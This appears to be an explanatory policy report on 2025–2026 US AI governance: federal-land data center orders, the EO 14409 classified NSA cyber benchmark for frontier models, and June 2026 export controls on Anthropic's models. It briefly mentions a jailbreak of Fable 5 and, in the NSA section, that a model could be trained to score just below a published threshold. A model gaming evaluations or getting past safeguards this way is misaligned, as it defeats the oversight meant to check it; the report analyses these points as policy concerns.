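Suppose a developer called Tern wants to build Juniper, a $9 billion, 300-megawatt data center on Energy Department land. Gas turbines without carbon capture will power it, an overseas fund will own 30 percent of it, and Tern will train its next flagship model there. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, Juniper can run 200,000 chips. At 40 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, which makes Juniper a frontier data center by 2025 standards.

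| Question | EO 14141 | EO 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order cover Juniper? | Yes, if officials judge that it can match the state of the art | Yes, because it needs more than 100 megawatts |
| Can it rely on gas alone? | No, Tern must secure enough new clean power | Yes, and the turbines are themselves covered components |
| Does the overseas fund matter? | Tern must report it if relevant to security, and the secretaries may limit its role | The order sets no condition |
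| Must Tern protect its model weights? | Yes, under federal standards | The order sets no condition |
| Must Tern cooperate in evaluations of its models? | Yes, under a memorandum and in recurring assessments | The order sets no condition |
| How does the department choose among bidders? | It considers sixteen criteria | It consults Commerce, with no listed criteria |

If Tern cut Juniper to 80 megawatts, the same training would take nearly eight weeks. Officials could still reasonably call Juniper a frontier data center under Biden's order. It would no longer qualify for faster permits under Trump's order, although the Energy Department could still offer land for it.

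### What the departments have selected

In April 2025, while EO 14141 was still in force, the Department of Energy named 16 candidate sites. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) kept close to Biden's schedule, with construction starting by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. It asked for comment on many topics, including physical and cyber security, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE announces 16 potential sites available for data centers*.

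On July 24, the day after Trump signed EO 14318, the Department of Energy chose four sites (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025): Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In slides posted by the National Academies, the department promised a competitive process for all four.

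In September 2025, the Department of Energy invited bids to build AI data centers at Idaho National Laboratory. It said it would judge them on technological readiness, financial feasibility and regulatory requirements (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE seeks data center proposals for Idaho National Lab*, 2025). Projects with new nuclear power would receive favorable consideration (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, 2025). The department used nearly the same criteria for Oak Ridge (Department of Energy, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). These criteria mostly test whether a bidder can pay for and finish the project.

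Three large selections followed in 2026:

- At Savannah River, the department's nuclear security agency chose the contractor Amentum on July 20 to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) cautions that this is not a final award and that any agreement must still pass safety and security evaluations.
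- At Paducah, the department chose Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus and NextEra Energy to power it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031.
- At Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio, SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt data center. It is leasing federal land and will begin with 189 acres, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026).

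Portsmouth was one of the 16 candidate sites, as CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* notes, but was not among the four chosen in July 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) mentions no competition or selection criteria, and it links part of the funding to a trade and investment agreement with Japan. Under EO 14141, the department would have had to hold a public competition for the site, and the order's investor conditions would likely have covered SoftBank's role.

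The department's announcements on Oak Ridge, Savannah River, Paducah and Portsmouth do not mention model weights or model evaluations. The leases may contain security terms, but a future bidder could not learn them from the announcements.

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is also pursuing data centers on its land. In March 2026 the Army signed conditional agreements with Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and with CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to Soha's *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese news report that cites Business Insider.

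### Objections to the two orders

Critics of Biden's approach argued that its requirements would slow construction. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed EO 14318 as part of a move away from "sequential, and regulation-heavy" projects. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watt's Next?* (2025) described the order as limiting requirements seen as obstacles to rapid construction. Under EO 14141, bidders would have had at most 30 days to prepare plans for financing, construction, labor, security and AI training.

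Biden had already defended his conditions in the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), saying that the country could build quickly while respecting local communities and without imposing new costs on families. His order also included measures to speed up construction, such as dedicated staff for environmental reviews and a goal of issuing all construction permits by the end of 2025.

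The complaint about delay is strongest against the clean-power condition. The plans for Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River all rely on new gas generation, at least at first, and EO 14141 would have required carbon capture or enough new clean power to cover the data centers' needs. The complaint is weaker against the security conditions. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) examined 31 candidate sites and found that nearly all lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center. A memorandum on model evaluations would not have worsened that shortage, so Trump could have dropped the clean-power rule and kept the evaluations.

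Opponents of the current policy have focused on land and the environment. The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, found 35 applications for data centers on public land. Its deputy director, Lauren Bogard, argues that none should proceed without site-specific environmental review and public input, according to TechRadar's *The US wants to fill thousands of acres of public land*. TechRadar also says that public land lets developers bypass environmental reviews. That claim is too broad, because a lease on a military base, for instance, is a federal action that still falls under the National Environmental Policy Act.

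The administration can partly answer the concern about costs, since the department's announcements on Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River all cite Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a commitment that data centers will not raise other customers' electricity bills. The pledge resembles one of Biden's conditions, but EO 14318 does not require it. On security, defenders can point out that each department may write its own terms. But RAND researchers recommend formal guidelines on security responsibilities for these partnerships, after a workshop exercise in which disputes over a federally approved site grew into overlapping legal, political and security crises.

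### How much precision ownership allows

Under EO 14110, Biden had to fit his demands on developers into a statute about defense production. The government has more freedom when it leases out land, because companies accept its terms by signing the lease. EO 14141 could therefore set detailed terms on power supply, investors and access to models. It could also have specified what would happen if a model failed an evaluation, but it did not. Trump's order could offer the same land, but it left nearly all the terms to the departments.

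Congress still sets some limits. Military leases normally last no more than five years, and a longer one requires a finding that it will promote the national defense or serve the public interest. The departments must also hold a competition unless they find that the public interest justifies an exception. The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains these rules and notes that the departments are also limited in practice because developers can build elsewhere. The Army and Air Force got mixed results when they sought data centers in 2025. Developers seemed wary of leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security when comparable private sites were available. Those solicitations did not include Biden's conditions, which would probably have made private land even more attractive.

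By late 2026, local opposition had made private sites harder to find, which strengthened the Army's position. On November 19 it invited proposals for power plants, with optional data centers, at nine bases. Bidders must be US-organized companies with majority domestic ownership. They must supply the base with backup power within an hour of a grid failure and maintain it for at least 14 days. For data centers, the Army most prefers secure facilities that can handle classified work. The Army set these terms without detailed instructions from the president, and they mainly protect the base and its power supply. None of the terms that the National Law Review describes provides for evaluating the models that a tenant might train there.

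## How the June 2026 order defines a covered frontier model

Donald Trump's EO 14409, of June 2, 2026, deals with AI models rather than the sites where companies train them. It creates a category, the "covered frontier model", for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and invites their developers to give the government early access. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order does not define "covered frontier model". Section 3, which creates the category, instructs officials to write the definition later, in secret.

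### The officials and the deadline

Section 3 puts three cabinet secretaries in charge. The treasury secretary acts directly. The secretary of war acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The secretary of homeland security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

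The three must consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST). The Commerce Department, which ran the reporting system for frontier models under Biden's EO 14110, only gives advice under this order. The order does not mention CAISI, the unit within NIST that already had agreements with developers to test models before release.

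Treasury is a less obvious choice than the other two. The order also puts it in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested that this may reflect Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in White House AI policy.

The secretaries had 60 days, until August 1, to develop a benchmarking process and design a voluntary framework for developers. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October.

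### What the benchmark measures

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring them. Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmarking process "to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and a threshold above which a model should count as covered. It does not set that threshold, specify a standard of evidence, or define "advanced". The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the classified process to produce that definition.

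Suppose a model finds 90 percent of the flaws that testers planted in a large program but can turn only 5 percent of them into working attacks. A second model finds half as many flaws but can break into a corporate network and steal files without human help. The first would be very useful to a defender, and the second would probably worry an intelligence agency more. Either model, both or neither could count as covered, depending on how the benchmark's designers weigh the tasks.

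They must also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. EO 14110 covered models regardless of their safeguards, but EO 14409 does not address the point. It also does not say whether an updated version of a covered model needs a new assessment.

It is also unclear who runs the tests. Under clause (a), the agencies assess models and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the fact sheet the White House issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". If companies run the tests, some of their staff will need security clearances. If the government runs them, a developer may learn only that its model is covered, not which tasks led to that result.

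Under the order's open wording, the agencies must "develop and maintain" the new benchmark, so they can add harder tasks as models improve without another order from the president. The disadvantage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), is that the government can also widen or narrow its review without telling the public or consulting anyone outside government.

### Who designates a model

The first sentence of clause (a) directs the three secretaries to "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. The second begins, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, designating each model, or both.

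The threshold is the more natural reading grammatically, because it is the only thing the first sentence requires anyone to determine. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* follows this wording closely. But on this reading, the first sentence assigns a job to three secretaries and the second reassigns it to an official who works for one of them. No particular official would be responsible for applying the threshold either, since clause (b) only lets developers approach "the Federal Government" about their models.

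Wilson Sonsini's lawyers instead think that the NSA director decides whether each model qualifies. This reading gives the officials separate jobs, with the secretaries setting the threshold and the director applying it. The phrase "such a determination" also suits a decision that officials will make many times. But this reading is harder to reconcile with the first sentence, which mentions designation only in passing. In a third reading, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director both sets the threshold and applies it.

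Whether the NSA director sets the threshold or only designates the models that meet it would matter if the agencies disagreed. Suppose Treasury wants to cover only models that can hack a bank without human help, while the director wants a much lower threshold. If the director sets the threshold, he must consult several officials, but they don't include the treasury and commerce secretaries, and none of them can veto his decision. If he only designates models, Treasury has as much say over the threshold as the Pentagon does.

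The combined reading is probably closest to how the system would work, because whoever sets a classified threshold is well placed to apply it, but the order's text doesn't settle which reading is right. The order gives developers no way to appeal a designation, and they could challenge one only under a statute or the Constitution.

### The 30-day access period

Clause (b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". The framework would let a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

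Under the order, developers may give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. Public release comes later, and section 3 sets no date for it. Many reports wrongly describe the access period as 30 days before public release, including the introduction to a set of expert reactions by Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) had already described the draft's 90-day period in the same way.

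Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* corrected the error soon after the signing. It added that partners' early access has no end date, so the government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The 30-day limit would not prevent this, although the order does not require it and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will usually want to sell it widely.

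Suppose a developer is training a model called Curlew and decides to take part. Its calendar might look like this:

| Date | Event | What the order supplies |
|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2026 | The developer asks whether Curlew is covered | The option to ask, but no date |
| September 28 | Testing begins | No date |
| October 19 | The NSA director designates Curlew | No time limit |
| October 26 | The government gets access | At most 30 days before release to partners |
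| November 9 | The developer and the government choose partners | No date |
| November 25 | The partners get Curlew | No date |
| January 20, 2027 | The public gets Curlew | No date |

The whole process takes 128 days, and the order limits only the 30 days between October 26 and November 25. Someone relying on the common misreport would expect Curlew's public release on November 25, eight weeks too early. The unpublished framework may supply some of the missing dates, but a developer could not plan a launch from the order alone. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers warned clients that officials have no deadline for answering the developer's first question.

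The 30 days are also a maximum with no minimum, so one day of access would satisfy the text. If the developer sells Curlew directly to the public without releasing it to partners first, the period has no event to count back from. The government would presumably also need some access to Curlew in September, before the 30 days begin, to test it. The order requires "appropriate" protection for confidentiality and intellectual property when the government receives a covered model, but it does not mention such protection for the earlier testing or for a model that turns out not to be covered.

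The order does not state what officials should do with their 30 days. They might look for flaws in critical software that the model could exploit, so that the software's owners can fix them first. They might also study how useful the model would be in the NSA's own operations. Clause (b) leaves it to the framework to limit the government's "use" of the model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advised developers to examine those terms carefully before they opt in.

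### Trusted partners and other recipients

Developers will "collaborate" with the government to select partners, for the purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria beyond that purpose. It also doesn't specify who decides if they disagree, but the scheme is voluntary, so a developer can presumably refuse a partner.

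Being chosen for early access could be very valuable. If Curlew finds flaws in software that two rival banks use, the bank with early access can repair its systems weeks before the other. The Cato Institute's Juan Londoño warned that the government could use the selection against companies that have a conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST publish criteria based on each partner's function. Publishing them would not expose anything about the benchmark, since an agency can explain why it prefers power companies without revealing how it tests a model.

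The order uses the category once more, in section 2. By July 2, CISA had to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This deadline was a month before the deadline for the threshold, so CISA had to plan access to covered models when there might not yet be any. The order does not specify whether a hospital that gets a model this way counts as a trusted partner. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* questioned whether such organizations have the staff to use the tools securely.

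### What the bar on licensing prevents

Clause (c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An agency therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to forbid a release.

The clause gives up little government power, because the order invokes no statute that could support a licensing system. It also leaves other laws unchanged. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers observed that it does not address export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. They added that the president could still demand information from developers, as Biden did. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models under export-control law.

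### How the text was made

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave roughly 50 organizations early access through a program called Project Glasswing, without releasing the model to the public, and expanded the program to about 200 organizations on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order's provision for trusted partners resembles Anthropic's program, except that the government helps choose the members.

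Officials had been considering pre-release reviews of models since at least the spring. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of the order would have made these reviews mandatory. By May 20, the draft made them voluntary, with a 90-day access period. That day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would not settle how to contain the risks of a dangerous model.

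The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing on May 21 but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the cancellation largely to a phone call that morning from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and slow American developers. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, citing Politico, puts his intervention on the previous evening. It also mentions another explanation, that the companies' chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

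Sacks's opponents wanted different things. Bessent reportedly took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted the president to sign. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to go further and require testing of advanced models.

Trump signed the order privately on June 2, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the final text is nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change in section 3 was to shorten the wait from 90 days to 30. The drafters also added the commerce secretary to the officials to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST, who works for the secretary. The draft already contained the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role, the phrase "other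 trusted partners" and the bar on licensing, so Sacks's reported fear about licensing shortened the wait but added no new safeguard to the text.

The law firm Jones Walker called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a tell". Its lawyers argued that losing two-thirds of the time would be a serious concession if the review did meaningful safety work, and that the administration made the cut because critics thought the review period hurt competitiveness. That fits the reported debate, but 90 days also had a practical problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and used the full period, the government could have had nearly all of them under review at once, compared with about two at a time under a 30-day period. There is no public evidence that officials made this calculation.

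### The NSA as judge

Some of the sharpest early criticism concerned the choice of an intelligence agency. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray noted that the classified process would not include public notice and comment, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. They added that a foreign company could get into trouble in its home country for giving an unreleased model to a US intelligence agency.

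Hickok (2026) objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the GAO. Researchers outside government will not be able to check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently, and a company whose model is covered would have no way to find out whether officials treated a competitor more leniently.

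The NSA also has an interest in the models it judges. On June 5, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that wants early use of powerful models has a reason to set the threshold low, because developers of designated models are invited to share them. Sharing is voluntary, which limits this risk.

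There are good arguments for involving the NSA and keeping the benchmark secret. The NSA finds flaws in foreign systems and protects American ones, so it should know what a dangerous cyber capability looks like. The main reason for secrecy, which Hickok herself gives, is that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published threshold.

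These arguments justify hiding the tasks and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving out a deadline for decisions, a route of appeal or a yearly count of designated models, none of which would help an attacker. To check the NSA's work without publishing it, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that research centers the Defense Department already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models in their own secure facilities. Officials would still make the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but it would separate the people who set the standard from those who verify the results.

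The order also excludes CAISI. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, an Atlantic Council expert, warned that the order sets up a second track for work CAISI had been leading, and that companies may not know which agency to deal with.

### Whether "voluntary" will hold

The order sets no penalty for developers that stay out of the framework. Critics disagree about the effect of this. Some expect developers to ignore the framework, while others expect them to feel that they cannot refuse to take part.

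DeBlanc-Knowles can easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Jones Walker's lawyers think the framework resembles oversight but lacks "the ability to say no". If the NSA concluded during its 30 days that Curlew could shut down regional power grids, Section 3 would let officials share the assessment and ask for a delay, but they would need authority under another law to impose one.

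Companies that stay out may, on the other hand, be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Ropes & Gray's lawyers used the phrase "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow" to summarize the risk that voluntary terms will become a standard of care.

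By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that this had already happened. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, relied mainly on the June restrictions on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's decision that month to limit a launch at the government's request. Those events are good evidence that refusing the government can hurt a company, but weaker evidence about the order itself, because the restrictions rested on export-control law, which the Commerce Department could have used without EO 14409.

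Large developers may also have reasons to welcome the arrangement. Just Security's article argues that leading companies can use it to present themselves as responsible and strengthen their position against smaller rivals, especially since the order has the agencies design the framework with developers and mentions no other outside group. If so, participation could be high even without threats.

The administration presents the voluntary terms as the order's main virtue. In its fact sheet, it contrasts them with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and promises to work with industry without picking winners and losers. BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before the signing, gave a more substantial defense. They accepted that a review period causes delay and that letting officials help choose partners gives them a way to favor companies.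 But they argued that the government would seek access to powerful models with or without an order. They preferred a known procedure to private requests on terms that officials set case by case, an arrangement that the former White House adviser Dean Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless".

That defense depends on developers being able to read the rules. The order names officials and limits one stage of access, but it leaves most of what developers would need to plan to the framework.

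### Dangers outside the test

The test in EO 14409 covers only cyber capabilities and omits the weapons and loss-of-control risks that EO 14110 also named. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which concerns threats such as cyberattacks. Hickok adds that the order omits privacy and civil liberties, even though it would give an intelligence agency early access to systems trained on large amounts of personal data.

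Nitansha Bansal, another Atlantic Council expert, thinks the administration was right to begin with cyber capabilities because their risks are more immediate and bear directly on national security. Cyber capabilities are also easier to test. An evaluator can check whether a model can break into a copy of a real network, but no one can safely check whether it helps an amateur release a pathogen. A narrow category also spares developers whose models pose no cyber threat from the delay.

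How many dangerous models a cyber test misses depends on how closely dangerous abilities go together. A general-purpose model that writes excellent attack software will often be strong at chemistry and biology too, so a cyber test may bring it to officials' attention anyway. The order would then allow them access to the model, though it does not require them to examine anything beyond its cyber skills. But a specialized model trained on DNA sequences would probably score close to zero on a hacking test, however useful it was for designing a virus. EO 14110 had a separate trigger for such models.

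## The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. EO 14409 had been issued ten days earlier, and officials had seven more weeks to decide which models it would cover. Two weeks after the Commerce order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in response to what it described as a White House request. Officials published no standard for either decision.

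### Eighteen days of controls, nineteen without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day. Bloomberg later obtained a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic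 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times. Export regulations do not count US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so the licence requirement applied to an engineer in California on a temporary work visa but not to a colleague with a green card.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It finished by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the letter, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

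Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. In another letter on June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The requirement still applied to Fable 5. On June 30 he removed it for both models, and on July 1 Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

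The legal controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) and Spencer Fane's article. The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days because Anthropic needed until July 1 to restore it. The bar on Mythos 5 ended after 14 days for organizations on Lutnick's list. Other Glasswing partners waited longer. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it said it was still coordinating with the government on giving them Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence.

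### Control by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and a company checks whether its product is on it.

The bureau can also write privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the bureau has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often precede a public rule. Nvidia received one in 2025, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes.

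Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, a section of the 2018 act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

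The substantive test is therefore whether the risk is unacceptable. The regulation limits the subject to foreign military intelligence, but it sets no probability or amount of harm that makes a risk unacceptable. Suppose officials think there is a 2 percent chance that a Chinese intelligence unit will get useful help from a model within a year. Under the regulation as written, one official could call that risk unacceptable because the damage might be severe, and another could accept it because the unit already has other tools.

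The letter's scope is harder to justify under this test. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world, including ordinary users with no ties to military intelligence. The department could argue that a hostile agency would otherwise open an account through a country not on the list. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but they called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

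A company has limited ways to challenge such a letter in court. The 2018 act exempts the department's decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's public comment requirements and ordinary route to judicial review, so the company can't rely on the usual argument that the agency gave inadequate reasons. It can still argue that the department exceeded its statutory power or violated the Constitution.

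Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the court to vacate the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the letter went beyond what Congress had authorized. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not rule on whether the department had the power it claimed.

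### Whether using a model is an export

The export regulations treat any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For example, if an AI developer in San Francisco gives controlled source code to an engineer on its staff who is an Indian citizen with a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India, even though the code never leaves the office.

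The rule fits employees who work directly with a model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, regards the weights as the clearest case for export control. But he notes that barring Anthropic's foreign researchers from the weights might have removed some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

Most people who lost access were customers, who send requests to a model on Anthropic's servers and never receive its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user gets no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that these opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the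 same way, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use.

One of the department's two possible replies is that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But under the regulations, giving a foreign person in the United States a program's object code (the version a computer runs) is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that, by the same reasoning, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because someone could copy the model through its answers.

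The other reply is that the models' answers could themselves be technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. An answer that contained such information about a cyberweapon could qualify, and the user would plainly have received it. This theory might support requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but not for harmless ones such as a translated menu. Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

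The department's authority therefore looks strong over model weights, arguable over some model answers, and weak over ordinary use, which made up most of what Anthropic shut off.

### The reasons that became public

Lutnick gave no reasons in his June 12 letter, according to Bloomberg, and a department spokesperson declined to comment. The public learned about the dispute mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, and from people speaking for or about the administration.

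Both sides agree that the trigger was a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way of getting the model to do something its safeguards should block, which Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor. It said that in its own tests, less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic's view that the threat was overstated, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

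According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks gave the government's side, saying that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and imposed the controls only after the company refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" operable. He no longer worked for the White House, and the department did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check his description.

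Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim had a single source and that Anthropic said officials never raised the matter. If the claim was true, it would fit the regulation on military intelligence much better than the jailbreak does.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests the department might have been applying. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do. If three unrestricted models can find the same flaw, controlling a fourth achieves little. Under a capability-based test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other available models share it. Anthropic's defense works only under the incremental-risk test. Hoefer thinks the capability-based test is stronger than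 its critics admit, because a government can't take a capability back once it has spread. It is also much easier to apply, since officials need to study one model instead of every comparable tool. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so the test could justify restricting almost any of them.

The phrase "unacceptable risk" allows either approach. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which four House members from both parties signed on June 18, addressed this ambiguity. The members asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had judged all of them by the same standard, and whether it had followed the act's process for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and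 who would decide.

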